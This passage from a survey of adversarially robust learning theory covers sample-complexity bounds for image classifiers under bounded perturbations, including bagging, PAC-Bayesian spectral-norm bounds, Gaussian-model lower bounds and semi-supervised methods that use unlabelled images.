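A counting argument explains the logarithm. With k versions of each of m images, there are mk images in all. By Sauer's lemma, a class of VC dimension V can label them in at most (e·mk/V)^V ways when mk is at least V. The logarithm of this number replaces ln K in the union bound, so that term grows with ln k rather than k, which matters for realistic attacks. An attacker who can move each of the 3,072 pixel values of a CIFAR-10 image by up to 8 steps in either direction has up to 17^3072 choices. That number has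 about 3,780 digits, but its natural logarithm is only about 8,700.

### Bagging

Montasser (2026), in *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity*, removes both the factor V* and the dependence on k from the number of examples. Bagging means training several classifiers on random resamples of the data and taking a majority vote. In Montasser's version, each round picks a number t between m/4 and m − 1 and draws t examples, with replacement, from the first t in the training set. It then trains a classifier to minimise the empirical adversarial risk on them. The theorem requires the following:

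- There are two classes, and the training examples are independent draws from P.
- Some classifier in the class has an adversarial risk of 0 under P.
- Training always finds a classifier in the class with the lowest possible empirical adversarial risk, and the same examples always lead to the same classifier.
- The number of rounds is at least a constant times V* + ln(1/δ).

With probability at least 1 − δ, the adversarial risk of the vote is at most a constant times (V + ln(1/δ))/m. This bound holds for any set of changes the attacker can make.

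The proof works because one altered image must fool at least half of the voters at once. Suppose a fixed rule, chosen without looking at the sample, assigns one altered version to each image. Classifying these altered images is an ordinary learning problem with VC dimension at most V, so standard theory bounds the average error. The proof applies this bound to the rule that picks, for each image, the version that fools the largest share of all the classifiers that training on random samples would produce. The bound holds because this rule depends on P but not on any particular sample. A single classifier lacks this protection because the attacker can look for its particular weak points, as in the example with 300 pictures.

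If no classifier in the class has zero adversarial risk, a related method achieves an adversarial risk within a constant times √( (V·ln²m + ln(1/δ)) / m ) of the lowest in the class. For linear classifiers V is about d, so the result is compatible with the Gaussian model of Schmidt and colleagues, in which an attack raises the number of labels needed from a constant to roughly √d.

The method can require many training runs. Montasser proves that for any learner that calls the training procedure fewer than V* times, there is a class on which the learner can fail, however many examples it has. The theorem's conditions are also hard to meet for deep networks. Adversarial training does not reliably find the lowest empirical adversarial risk, and no known network has zero adversarial risk on CIFAR-10. V usually grows with the number of parameters, so V/m can exceed 1 for a network with millions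 of parameters and 50,000 training images. The theorem gives a reason to try voting among robust networks, but it does not give a useful bound on their adversarial risk.

### Robustness to most perturbations

Another way to reduce the number of labelled examples needed is to require a weaker form of robustness. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (Robey, 2024) discusses probabilistic robustness, a compromise between average-case and worst-case performance. One version counts a classifier as robust on an image if a change drawn at random from the attacker's set causes an error with probability at most ρ, where ρ is small.

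In the example with 300 pictures, every classifier in the class is robust in the new sense, so the learner needs no examples. Each classifier has at most one weak point near any picture, and a change drawn from a continuous distribution hits that point with probability 0.

A developer can add one random change to each training image and train on the changed images. These are m independent draws from an ordinary distribution, so ordinary VC bounds apply and a proper learner is enough. Let r be the classifier's error rate on new images with random changes. The share of images on which more than a fraction ρ of the changes cause an error is at most r/ρ. For example, if r = 0.001, more than 1% of the changes cause an error on at most 10% of images. If a perfect classifier exists, r falls roughly like V/m, where V is the VC dimension, so this argument requires about 1/ρ times as many examples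 as ordinary learning and gives no guarantee at ρ = 0.

Linear classifiers show why the requirement is so much weaker. If a classifier has 784 equal weights and its weight vector has length 1, an attacker who can change each pixel by up to ε = 0.1 can lower the score by 2.8. If each pixel instead changes by +0.1 or −0.1 at random, the changes mostly cancel, and by Hoeffding's inequality at most 1% of these perturbations lower the score by more than 0.30. In the capacity term, √(2·ln(1/ρ)) can therefore replace √d, which reduces that factor from 28 to about 3 for ρ = 0.01. Probabilistic robustness is a guarantee against random noise, but not against an attacker who searches for the most harmful change, because that attacker will find the one that lowers the score by 2.8.

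### PAC-Bayesian bounds with spectral norms

PAC-Bayesian bounds measure capacity by how precisely one must specify the trained weights. The developer fixes a distribution over weights, called the prior, before seeing the data. Adding random noise to the trained weights gives a second distribution, and the capacity term grows with the KL divergence from this distribution to the prior. More noise makes the divergence smaller, but the noise must be small enough that it usually changes the network's outputs by less than a quarter of the margin γ. A network that amplifies small changes in its weights tolerates less noise, so it has a larger capacity term.

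Jin, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *S2O*, state the resulting bound for adversarial risk, which they credit to Xiao and colleagues. Consider a ReLU network with L layers of H units each, images of length at most a, and an attacker who can move an image by a distance of at most ε. With probability at least 1 − δ, the adversarial risk under the 0-1 loss is at most the share of training examples that lack margin γ under attack, plus a term of order

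√( ( (a + ε)² · L² · H · ln(LH) · Φ + ln(Lm/δ) ) / (γ²m) ).

Φ is the product of the squared spectral norms of all the layers, multiplied by a sum over layers. Each layer's term in the sum is the total of its squared weights divided by its squared spectral norm. This ratio is 1 if the layer stretches vectors in only one direction, and can be as large as H if it stretches them equally in all directions.

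The table shows how much the main part of this term changes for a network with ten layers of 100 units and images of length 10, if everything else in the formula stays the same.

| Change | Factor by which the term changes |
|---|---|
| Four times as many labelled examples | 0.5 |
| Half the margin γ | 2 |
| 400 units per layer instead of 100 | 2.2 |
| Spectral norm of every layer 2 instead of 1 | 1,024 |
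| Attack with ε = 0.5 instead of no attack | 1.05 |

The attack budget thus has little direct effect here, though it matters more if the attacker can change every pixel. Changing each of 784 pixels by 0.1 moves an image by 2.8, so a + ε rises from 10 to 12.8, the same increase as in the linear case. An earlier bound by Farnia and colleagues, which Jin and colleagues also state, depends far more on the attack. It covers particular attack algorithms and contains an extra factor that grows with ε and with the spectral norms. For ten layers with spectral norms of 1, ε = 0.5 and a loss gradient of length at least 0.1, that factor is 51.

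The spectral norms and the margin have to be judged together. Doubling the weights in every layer of a ten-layer ReLU network multiplies its outputs and margins by 1,024 but does not change its predictions. If γ is scaled by the same factor, the main part of the term does not change either. That part is small only if the network's margins on attacked training images are large relative to the product of its spectral norms, or if m is large enough to compensate.

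## How unlabelled examples replace labelled ones in a Gaussian model

To prove that robustness needs more labelled examples than ordinary accuracy does, we need a lower bound that holds for every learning algorithm, since an upper bound only shows how many examples are enough. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved such a lower bound in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, for a model in which the two classes are overlapping Gaussian clouds. A year later, three groups independently showed that unlabelled examples can replace nearly all the extra labelled ones in this model.

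### Two overlapping clouds

An image is a list of d numbers. Its label y is +1 ("cat") or −1 ("dog") with equal probability, and

x = y · μ + noise.

The average cat image is μ and the average dog image is −μ. Each coordinate has independent normal noise with standard deviation σ. The attacker may change every coordinate by up to ε, and the learner has to estimate μ from examples.

The coordinates of μ are about 1 in size, so μ has a length of about √d. The calculations below treat them as draws from a standard normal distribution, as Schmidt and colleagues do in their lower bound. For the noise they follow Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, who set σ² = √(m₀ · d). Here m₀ is roughly the number of labelled examples that gives fair ordinary accuracy. (They write n₀, but it counts labels.)

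With m₀ = 10, d = 10^10 and ε = 0.5, σ is 562, so a single coordinate carries almost no information about the class, and a classifier has to combine very many of them. A linear classifier with μ as its weights would give cat images an average score 178 standard deviations above zero. An attack would lower this score by 71 standard deviations, to 107. A nearly perfect robust classifier therefore exists, and the only difficulty is estimating μ.

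### Why errors that cancel without an attack add up under one

The simplest learner averages y · x over its m labelled examples. Multiplying by y turns each dog image into a noisy copy of μ, so the average θ is μ plus an error with standard deviation σ/√m in each coordinate. The classifier labels an image x "cat" when the score θ · x is positive.

With 100 labelled examples, the error in each coordinate is about 56, although the coordinate itself is only about 1. The classifier is still accurate because the errors in θ are as often positive as negative, so they nearly cancel in the average score for a new cat image. That average is about 10 billion. Noise in the new image gives the score a standard deviation of 3.2 billion, so the average is 3.2 standard deviations above zero and the error rate is 0.08%.

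As with any linear classifier, an attacker who knows the weights can lower the score by ε · Σ|θ_i|. The errors cannot cancel in this sum because every term is an absolute value. The average |θ_i| is about 45, so the attack lowers the score by 0.5 · 45 · 10^10, or about 225 billion, which is more than twenty times the signal.

In general, the signal measured in standard deviations is close to

1 / √( √(m₀/d) + m₀/m ),

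which is about √(m/m₀) when m is small. The attack subtracts about 0.8 · ε · (d/m₀)^(1/4) standard deviations whatever m is. The table gives the results for the example.

| Labelled examples m | Signal | Signal left after the attack | Error without attack | Error under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0 | −70 | 16% | 100% |
| 100 | 3.2 | −68 | 0.08% | 100% |
| 10,000 | 31 | −40 | 0% | 100% |
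| 60,000 | 71 | 0.1 | 0% | 47% |
| 70,000 | 76 | 4.8 | 0% | 0% |
| unlimited | 178 | 107 | 0% | 0% |

Carmon and colleagues prove a looser version of these figures. If d/m₀ is large enough, m₀ labelled examples bring the ordinary error to at most one third, and 4ε² · √(m₀ · d) labelled examples, about 316,000 in this example, bring the error under attack to at most 0.1%.

### The lower bound

Could a better algorithm than averaging manage with 100 labels? Schmidt and colleagues prove that it could not. In the scaling of Carmon and colleagues, if

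m ≤ m₀ · ε² · √(d/m₀) / (8 · ln d),

then the expected adversarial risk of any learning algorithm, under the 0-1 loss, is at least ½ · (1 − 1/d). A classifier that always answers "cat" has a risk of ½, so learning from this few labels is almost useless for robustness.

The proof uses the distribution of μ given the sample, which is normal and centred on a point z, the average θ shrunk towards zero. For anyone who has only the sample, new cat images are therefore normally distributed around z and new dog images around −z, with the same spread. If no coordinate of z is larger than ε, the attacker can subtract z from every cat image and add z to every dog image. Both classes then have the same distribution, centred at zero, and no classifier trained on the sample can tell them apart. The attacker needs the training data for this but not the classifier.

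The error in the theorem is an average over both the samples and the mean μ, which is drawn from a normal distribution. Carmon and colleagues leave the average over μ out of their statement, but it is essential because, for any fixed μ, an algorithm that ignores its data and always outputs the classifier for that μ would be robust without any labels.

In the example, the theorem's limit is about 430 labelled examples, while averaging needs 60,000 or more. The gap is this large partly because the theorem simplifies a sharper bound from the proof, in which the risk is at least half the probability that every coordinate of z is within ε of zero. The table compares the two bounds for m₀ = 10 and ε = 0.5.

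| Dimension d | Limit in the theorem | Labels at which the sharper formula still gives a risk of 0.49 | Labels with which averaging reaches a risk of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^6 | 7 | 25 | 1,500 |
| 10^8 | 54 | 195 | 8,200 |
| 10^10 | 430 | 1,600 | 66,000 |

At d = 10^6, the theorem covers only samples of seven or fewer examples, which is below m₀, so it does not show that robustness needs more labels than reasonable ordinary accuracy does. The sharper formula does show this. With 25 labelled examples, averaging gives an ordinary error of about 6%, but no algorithm can get its adversarial risk much below one half. At d = 3,072, the dimension of CIFAR-10 images, the theorem's limit is less than one example and the sharper formula's is about two. The lower bound is therefore a result about very high dimensions, and it does not establish how many labels are needed for real images of CIFAR-10's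 size.

Schmidt and colleagues originally set the noise so that a single labelled example gives an ordinary error of at most 1%. In that scaling, robustness requires at least on the order of ε²√d/ln d labelled examples, and on the order of ε²√d are enough. These bounds differ only by a factor of ln d, so the √d growth is inherent to the model.

Not every model requires more labels for robustness than for ordinary accuracy. Schmidt and colleagues also study images whose coordinates are all +1 or −1, like black and white pixels. Each coordinate matches a fixed pattern for the class slightly more often than not. One label is again enough for good ordinary accuracy, and linear classifiers again need on the order of √d labels to become robust. But a classifier that first rounds every coordinate to +1 or −1 needs only one label to be robust too, because rounding undoes any attack with ε below 1.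 For example, a coordinate that the attacker lowers from 1 to 0.4 goes back to 1.

### Self-training

Labels matter in the averaging rule only because they decide whether to add x or subtract it. A classifier with fair accuracy can make most of these decisions itself. Carmon and colleagues use it as follows:

1. Average y · x over the labelled examples to get a first classifier.
2. Give each of the n unlabelled images the pseudo-label that this classifier predicts.
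3. Average pseudo-label times image over the unlabelled examples to get the final classifier.

With ten labels in the example, the first classifier gets 16% of images wrong. Out of 1,000 unlabelled images, about 840 therefore contribute +μ to the sum and 160 contribute −μ, so the average is 0.68 · μ plus noise. The wrong pseudo-labels shorten the μ term but don't change its direction, and a linear classifier's predictions depend only on the direction of its weights. The noise shrinks like σ/√n, so with enough unlabelled images the average points in nearly the same direction as μ.

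This argument has a gap, because the errors in the pseudo-labels are not random. The first classifier errs on images whose noise points against its weights, so noise times pseudo-label does not average to zero. However, the pseudo-label depends on the noise only along the direction of those weights, so the noise still averages out in the other d − 1 directions. In the example, the part that does not average out has a length of about 270, compared with 68,000 for 0.68 · μ.

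Carmon and colleagues prove that with at least m₀ labelled examples and

n ≥ m₀ · 288 · ε² · √(d/m₀)

unlabelled ones, the expected adversarial risk is at most 0.1%, again provided that d/m₀ is large enough. In the example this is about 23 million unlabelled images, 72 times the number of labelled images in their guarantee for averaging. Most of that factor comes from caution in the proof, which allows the average to shrink to μ/6 instead of 0.68 · μ.

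With a shrinkage factor of 0.68, n pseudo-labelled images are about as useful as 0.68² · n, or 0.47 · n, correctly labelled ones. The table uses this to estimate how many unlabelled images the method needs for a risk of 0.1% in the example.

| Labelled examples m | Wrong pseudo-labels | Unlabelled examples needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38% | 1.1 million |
| 10 | 16% | 142,000 |
| 40 | 2.3% | 73,000 |
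| 100 | 0.08% | 66,500 |

The first few labels are therefore worth far more than later ones. Going from one label to ten reduces the number of unlabelled images needed by more than 900,000, or about 100,000 per added label. Once the pseudo-labels are nearly all correct, another label improves them very little and is worth about as much as another unlabelled image. In PUAT's theorem, by contrast, the weights in the training loss determined the relative value of labelled and unlabelled examples.

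No number of unlabelled images can replace the last label, because the two clouds look the same if the classes trade places.

### Two other routes to the same conclusion

Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues (2019), in *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?*, analyse the same procedure with a single labelled example. Zhai, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data*, also need only one label but use it last. They first find the direction v in which the unlabelled images vary most. The noise has variance σ² in every direction, and the difference between the classes adds a variance of about d along μ, so v points approximately along μ or −μ. They then use the labelled image to determine which.

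| | Carmon and colleagues | Uesato and colleagues | Zhai and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method | Pseudo-label, then average | Pseudo-label, then average | Direction of greatest variance |
| Noise σ | (m₀ · d)^(1/4) | At most d^(1/4)/32 | Of order d^(1/4) |
| Labelled examples | m₀ | 1 | 1 |
| Unlabelled examples | 288 · ε² · √(m₀ · d) | 256 · ε² · √d | Of order d |
| Attack budget ε | Below ½ | Up to ¼ | Up to ½ |
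| Guaranteed adversarial risk | 0.1% | 1% | 1% |

For very weak attacks, with ε at most d^(−1/4)/4, Uesato and colleagues need only 100 unlabelled examples.

The noise limit makes the problem much easier. At d = 10^10 and ε = 0.25, σ is at most 9.9, and one labelled image is enough to produce almost perfect pseudo-labels. The theorem then requires 1.6 million unlabelled images, but under the formulas above, averaging five labelled images would also give a robust classifier. The unlabelled images therefore save four labels. This saving grows like √d, so it becomes large in much higher dimensions.

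The order of d in the result of Zhai and colleagues would be a serious drawback, since it means more than 10 billion unlabelled images in the running example, but it seems to come from the proof rather than the method. Their lemma bounds the error in the direction v by a small constant plus a term roughly proportional to σ/√n. That term is already small once n is well above σ², which is of order √d, but the lemma assumes that n is larger than d.

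### When the clusters are not the classes

All three results assume that the two clouds are the two classes. Carmon and colleagues noted in 2019 that this Gaussian model was the only known formal example in which every algorithm needs more labels for robustness than for accuracy, so the theoretical evidence rested on a very particular distribution.

Suppose that half the cat images and half the dog images were taken indoors, and that indoor and outdoor images are twice as far apart as cat and dog images, along a direction unrelated to μ. The direction of greatest variance then separates indoor from outdoor images. The method of Zhai and colleagues finds this direction, so its final classifier is right about the animal half the time.

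Self-training can fail as well. A sample of ten labelled images might contain six that show a cat indoors or a dog outdoors, and four that show the reverse. The first classifier then gives some weight to the setting and, with the values of the running example, gets 23% of animals wrong. Its pseudo-labels agree with the animal more often than with the setting, but the setting moves the images twice as far, so it dominates the second average. The final classifier therefore sorts every image by its setting and has an error of 50%, so using the unlabelled images made it worse. In the original model, a first classifier with an error of 23% would have been good enough for self-training to work. About three quarters of samples of ten have a split at least this uneven, in one direction or the other.

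### Irrelevant and shifted unlabelled images

Unlabelled images collected from the internet will include some that belong to neither class. Carmon and colleagues model these as noise that does not depend on μ. If only a share α of the unlabelled images is relevant, the signal in the average shrinks to α times its size, because the irrelevant images get arbitrary pseudo-labels and contribute nothing to it. The noise in the average stays the same. To restore the signal-to-noise ratio, the noise must shrink by the same factor, which takes 1/α² times as many images.

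With α = 0.1, self-training therefore needs 100 times as many unlabelled images in total, and ten times as many relevant ones. Carmon and colleagues prove that, for some means μ, self-training cannot improve on this by more than a constant factor. Discarding the irrelevant images would remove the whole penalty, so filtering may help more than collecting more images.

Unlabelled images may also show the right classes but come from a different source, such as another camera. If their class means are ±μ′ instead of ±μ, the final classifier approaches μ′ as n grows, and more images from the same source cannot correct it. The effect on robustness depends on the angle between μ and μ′. In the running example, the classifier built on μ′ remains robust as long as the angle is below about 66 degrees, because the attack removes only 40% of the signal of a perfectly aligned classifier. Beyond that angle,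 it fails under attack on almost every image. The model tolerates such a large angle because its classes are extremely far apart along μ.

In *Out-of-Domain Unlabeled Data Improves Generalization*, Saberi, Najafi and colleagues (2024) drop the assumption that the classes are far apart. In their model, the mean and noise of the unlabelled images may differ slightly from those of the labelled ones. They train a classifier to minimise the worst-case loss on the labelled images plus a penalty on the unlabelled ones. The penalty is the worst-case loss with the classifier's own predictions as labels. It is high when the boundary runs through a region with many images, so minimising it pushes the boundary into regions with fewer.

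Their adversary shifts the data distribution within a limited Wasserstein distance, so their guarantees do not carry over directly to attacks with a budget of ε per coordinate. They find that the method beats learning from the m labelled examples alone once n is at least of order m²/d. With d = 1,000 and 10,000 labels, that is about 100,000 unlabelled images, ignoring constants. Doubling the number of labels quadruples the number of unlabelled images needed.

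Saberi and colleagues also show how unlabelled examples can replace labelled ones for ordinary accuracy. For a target error η, about d/η labelled and d/η⁶ unlabelled examples do at least as well as d/η² labelled ones. With d = 1,000 and η = 0.1, and again ignoring constants, 10,000 labelled and a billion unlabelled examples match 100,000 labelled ones, so it takes about 11,000 unlabelled examples to replace each labelled one. These are upper bounds, so fewer may be enough, but they suggest that unlabelled data are a much poorer substitute when the classes overlap heavily than in the model of Schmidt and colleagues.

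### The model in recent work

Researchers still use the Gaussian model to justify training methods. In *Robust Alignment*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) use it to argue for consistency regularisation, which trains a network to give similar predictions for different versions of an image. According to their theorem, which has the same noise limit and estimator as the one by Uesato and colleagues, an order of √d unlabelled examples closes the gap between ordinary and robust learning. They present this as a reason to expect that consistency regularisation can reduce the trade-off between accuracy and robustness.

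The model supports that argument only weakly. Carmon and colleagues point out that any linear classifier close enough to the direction of μ has both ordinary and robust accuracy in this model. The two require different numbers of labels, but a learner with enough data faces no trade-off between them.

The theorem also requires new unlabelled images, whereas Wang and colleagues note that methods of this kind usually make the "unlabelled" images by altering the labelled ones, for example by cropping or mirroring them. In the Gaussian model, a copy of an image with extra noise contains the same error about μ as the original. With 100 labelled images in the running example, the error in each coordinate of the average is 56, and adding a million such copies would not reduce it. Mirroring can reduce the error if the average cat looks the same in a mirror, because averaging an image with its reflection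 then cancels part of the noise. That improvement comes from knowing that μ is symmetric, and it is at most what another 100 labelled images would give.

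## Labelled and unlabelled examples without a model of the data

The Gaussian results depend on clouds of images that coincide with the classes. Unlabelled images can also help without any such model.

### The part of adversarial risk that needs no labels

Call an image unstable for a classifier h if the attacker can change h's prediction on it, and let S(h) be the share of unstable images under P. Zhai and colleagues start from the inequality mentioned earlier for the 0-1 loss,

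R_adv(h) ≤ R(h) + S(h).

This holds because, whenever an attacker can make h misclassify an image, h is either already wrong on the unaltered image, which R(h) counts, or right on the unaltered image and wrong on an altered version. In the second case, the prediction changes, which S(h) counts.

The sum can exceed the adversarial risk only because it counts an image twice when h is both wrong and unstable on it. The excess is therefore at most R(h), which is small for an accurate classifier. For Mądry's standard MNIST network, it is at most 0.8 percentage points. For a classifier that is wrong on half of all images and unstable on all of them, the sum is 1.5 and the adversarial risk is 1.

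Zhai and colleagues then apply the standard Rademacher bound to the ordinary risk. With probability at least 1 − δ, every h in the class satisfies

R_adv(h) ≤ S(h) + empirical risk of h + 2 · Rad + 3√( ln(2/δ) / (2m) ).

Here Rad is the complexity of the ordinary losses, so the attack no longer affects the term that depends on labels. The number of unlabelled examples, n, does not appear, because S(h) is the true share of unstable images. A developer has to estimate S(h) from n images, and that estimate requires its own capacity term.

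Suppose the capacity term is 2/√m for the ordinary risk and 20 divided by the square root of the sample size for both the unstable share and the adversarial risk. The developer has 4,000 labelled and 400,000 unlabelled images. The trained network misclassifies 5% of the labelled images and fails under attack on 25% of them, and it is unstable on 20% of the unlabelled images. At δ = 0.05 in total, the two approaches compare as follows.

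| Quantity bounded | Observed | Capacity term | Confidence term | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial risk, from labelled images only | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.06 | 0.63 |
| Ordinary risk, from labelled images | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Unstable share, from unlabelled images | 0.20 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.24 |

The last two rows give a bound of 0.39 on the adversarial risk, compared with 0.63 from labels alone. The gain comes entirely from the assumption that the attack raises the capacity term. The attack does not raise this term for a fixed classifier or a short list of classifiers, so the decomposition gives no gain in those cases.

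For some classes, no number of unlabelled images makes the observed unstable share reliable for all classifiers at once. In the earlier example with 300 cat pictures, every picture had the same label, so the learner only had to find out which pictures occur. Unlabelled images are enough for that, but proper learners still fail on the combined class that Montasser and colleagues built from such examples, so a general theorem needs improper learners.

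### One dimension for labels and another for the total

Attias, Hanneke and Mansour (2022), in *A Characterization of Semi-Supervised Adversarially Robust PAC Learnability*, determine how many labelled and unlabelled examples are enough to learn a robust classifier for any distribution and any attacker. The learner must know, for each image x, the set A(x) of versions the attacker can make. There are two labels, and they first assume that some classifier in the hypothesis class has an adversarial risk of 0.

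The analysis uses two variants of the VC dimension V. The first, V_A, is the size of the largest set of images such that, for every way of labelling them, some classifier gives each image and all its altered versions the chosen label. For V, the classifier only has to give the chosen labels to the images themselves.

The second, RS_A, is the robust shattering dimension, the largest k for which some k images x₁, …, x_k have the following property. Each x_i has two source images, z_i⁺ and z_i⁻, and the attacker can turn either of them into x_i. For every choice of one source image from each pair, some classifier labels all versions of each chosen z_i⁺ as +1 and all versions of each chosen z_i⁻ as −1.

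A learner who has seen neither source image of a pair cannot know how to label x_i, but seeing one of them, even without a label, may be enough. This is why RS_A limits the total number of examples, while V_A limits the number of labels. The three dimensions always satisfy V_A ≤ RS_A ≤ V.

In an example that Attias and colleagues take from Montasser and colleagues, the difference between the first two can be arbitrarily large. Suppose there are 1,000 pairs of pictures, each with one picture of a cat and one of a dog. The attacker can turn either picture in a pair into the same shared image, and the two pictures have no other altered version in common. Every classifier in the class correctly labels all the pictures and all their other altered versions. It labels each shared image either "cat" or "dog", and the class contains a classifier for every combination of these labels. A classifier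 that labels a shared image "cat" is robust on that pair's cat and vulnerable on its dog.

V_A is 0, because no classifier labels a cat picture "dog" or a dog picture "cat". RS_A is 1,000, with the shared images as the x_i. (The formula printed in the appendix gives the robust picture of a pair the same label in both cases. For RS_A to be large, the labels must be opposite, as they are here.)

Now suppose that only one picture of each pair ever occurs, and that these 1,000 pictures are equally common. The learner must identify them. After 500 training images, it has seen about 39% of these pictures. For the other 61%, it can only guess how to label the shared image, so its expected adversarial risk is about 0.30. Reducing this risk to 0.05 takes about 2,300 images, none of which needs a label. A supervised learner, which uses only labelled examples, would need labels for all of them. The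 number of labels it needs grows without limit as the number of pairs increases.

### Few labels, then many pseudo-labels

If the learner knew exactly which images occur, it could discard every classifier that is unstable on any of them. Learning among the rest is an ordinary problem with a VC dimension of at most V_A, so on the order of (V_A + ln(1/δ))/η labelled examples are enough for an adversarial risk of η. A finite unlabelled sample does not give this knowledge, so Attias and colleagues use a different method:

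1. For each classifier, replace its answer on every unstable image by a special mark that always counts as a mistake. This reduces the VC dimension of the class from V to V_A.
2. Use the m labelled examples to learn a predictor h₁ from this modified class, with an ordinary error of at most η/3.
3. Give each of the n unlabelled images the label that h₁ predicts.
4. Run a supervised robust learner on these pseudo-labelled images to get the final classifier h₂.

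The predictor h₁ does not have to be robust, because it only labels unaltered images. For a target of η = 0.03, at most 1% of the pseudo-labels are wrong, so the perfect robust classifier has an adversarial risk of at most 1% when measured against them. The robust learner in step 4 comes within one percentage point of that, so h₂ has an adversarial risk of at most 2% on the pseudo-labels. Switching to the true labels adds at most another percentage point, so the adversarial risk of h₂ is at most 3%.

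Apart from logarithms, the method needs on the order of

m = (V_A + ln(1/δ)) / η and n = (V · V* + ln(1/δ)) / η

examples, where V* is the dual VC dimension. The value of n comes from the supervised learner of Montasser and colleagues. With V_A = 5, V = V* = 50 and η = 0.05, and ignoring constants and logarithms, this means 100 labelled and 50,000 unlabelled images. Even with unlimited unlabelled images, no method can work with fewer than on the order of V_A/η labels. If the unlabelled sample is finite, m + n must also be at least of order RS_A/η.

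A better supervised robust learner in step 4 reduces n. The learner must tolerate wrong labels, so Montasser's bagging theorem does not apply, because it requires the class to contain a perfect classifier. His related method for classes without a perfect classifier does apply, and it replaces V · V*/η with about V/η². In the example, this reduces the number of unlabelled images from 50,000 to 20,000. The reduction is much larger when V* is exponential in V.

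If a perfectly robust classifier exists, the first two steps alone give ordinary accuracy with about V_A/η labels, even when V is infinite. For linear classifiers on images of length at most 1, with an attacker who can move an image by a distance of 0.1, Attias and colleagues give V_A as 1/0.1², or 100. V is 3,073 for images with 3,072 pixel values, and it grows with the number of pixels while V_A does not.

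### When no classifier in the class is perfect

If the lowest adversarial risk in the class is ν, the same method guarantees an adversarial risk of at most 3ν + η. This guarantee holds with on the order of V_A/η² labelled and V · V*/η² unlabelled examples, again ignoring logarithms.

The factor of 3 comes from the pseudo-labels. About a fraction ν of them may be wrong, so the best classifier may have an adversarial risk of 2ν when measured against the pseudo-labels. Switching back to the true labels can add another ν. If ν is 0.10, the guarantee is therefore 0.30 + η. With two classes, always predicting the more common class has a risk of at most ½, so the guarantee is vacuous once ν reaches one sixth.

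To reach ν + η instead, a learner needs on the order of RS_A/η² labels, even if it knows the distribution of images exactly. Suppose both pictures in each of the cat and dog pairs occur equally often and some of their labels are wrong. A classifier can be robust on only one picture in each pair. It should be robust on the picture whose label is more often right, but unlabelled images contain no information about which one that is.

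Attias and colleagues also show that, for some classes, a learner with only about V_A labels cannot guarantee a factor below 3/2. They leave open which factor between 3/2 and 3 is best possible. Labels therefore remain valuable to a developer whose best networks still fail on a large share of attacked images, no matter how many unlabelled images the developer has.

### How little unlabelled data help ordinary learning

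If the attacker cannot change anything, A(x) contains only x, so V_A, RS_A and V are all equal and the saving disappears. This agrees with an older result about ordinary learning. In *Does Unlabeled Data Provably Help?*, Ben-David, Lu and Pál (2008) conclude that unlabelled examples cannot improve the guarantees on sample size without very strong assumptions. For basic classes on the real line and smooth distributions, they prove that even full knowledge of the distribution reduces the number of labels needed by at most a constant factor, such as 2.

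A classifier with one threshold shows where such a factor can come from. Suppose the highest number labelled "dog" in the sample is 0.3 and the lowest labelled "cat" is 0.4. The true threshold lies between them, and 4% of all images fall in this gap. A learner that knows the distribution can place its threshold so that half of these images lie on each side, which limits its error to 2%. A learner that does not know it might choose a point with almost all of them on one side, so its error could be close to 4%. To bring that limit down to 2%, it would have to halve the gap, which takes about twice as many labels.

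They also warn that a learner that relies on clusters can go wrong even when each class has a single peak. A method that puts the boundary where images are rarest may miss the best boundary, which runs where the two classes are equally common.

Later work found larger savings outside these classes. *Unlabeled Data Does Provably Help* (Darnstädt, Simon and Szörényi, 2013), as reported by Attias and colleagues, showed that the ratio of the number of labels needed without unlabelled data to the number needed with it can grow without limit for classes of infinite VC dimension. This ratio stays bounded if the class contains both constant classifiers, which each give the same label to every example.

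Some distributions of images are much easier than the worst case, so Dughmi and Pour (2026), in *Relatively Smart II*, ask how close a learner can come to a method designed for the distribution at hand. They compare the learner only with methods whose error can be certified from unlabelled images. The certificate is a number computed from m unlabelled images, and its average must never be lower than the method's error, even if the images come from a different distribution.

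With m labels and about 2m(m+1)/η unlabelled images, their learner comes within η of any error that can be certified at sample size m. For m = 100 and η = 0.05, that is 404,000 unlabelled images. The learner pools all its images with the one it has to classify, then uses the best method for the uniform distribution over this pool. The pool is large enough that 101 random draws from it contain a repeat only about 1% of the time, so a certificate based on 100 images is almost unaffected by whether they come from the pool or the real distribution.

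Without unlabelled images, a learner needs nearly m² labels to stay within a constant factor of the same benchmark. But saving labels with unlabelled images requires a very large amount of computation. Dughmi and Pour prove that a learner still needs nearly m² labels if it can access the class only through a polynomial number of queries, each returning a classifier with the fewest errors on some dataset. This is true even if the learner knows the distribution of images. Their results concern ordinary error, so they do not limit the savings that Attias and colleagues found under attack.

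Unlabelled data can also help when one model must balance several tasks. In *On the sample complexity of semi-supervised multi-objective learning*, Wegel, So and colleagues (2025) suppose that each task's best model lies in a small class, but good compromises exist only in a larger one. For the squared loss or cross-entropy, under suitable conditions, the number of labels needed depends only on the small classes, and the capacity of the large class affects only the number of unlabelled examples needed. This is close to the result of Attias and colleagues, and the method again uses pseudo-labels.

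This reduction in labels does not occur under the 0-1 loss. With K tasks and a large class of VC dimension V, a learner that must find the best compromise for every weighting of the tasks needs on the order of K · V/η² labels, even if it knows the distributions of inputs and the best classifier for each task. Suppose one task gives an image the label "cat" with probability 0.51 and another gives it "dog" with probability 0.99. If both tasks matter equally, the compromise should be "dog", but the learner can tell from the two best classifiers only that the tasks disagree. Under the squared loss, the best predictors are the probabilities themselves, so the learner can work out the compromise without further labels.

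### Attacks with no limit

All the guarantees for robust learning so far require the learner to know what the attacker can do to each image. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) drops this requirement, so its guarantee also covers unrestricted adversarial examples from any generator. The guarantee relies on letting the classifier abstain and see all the test inputs, without labels, before deciding which ones to answer.

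The learner first trains a classifier h on m labelled draws from P. Then n test inputs are drawn from P, and an attacker who knows h, the training data and the algorithm can replace any number of them with arbitrary inputs. The true label must still be a fixed function of the input, from a class with VC dimension V.

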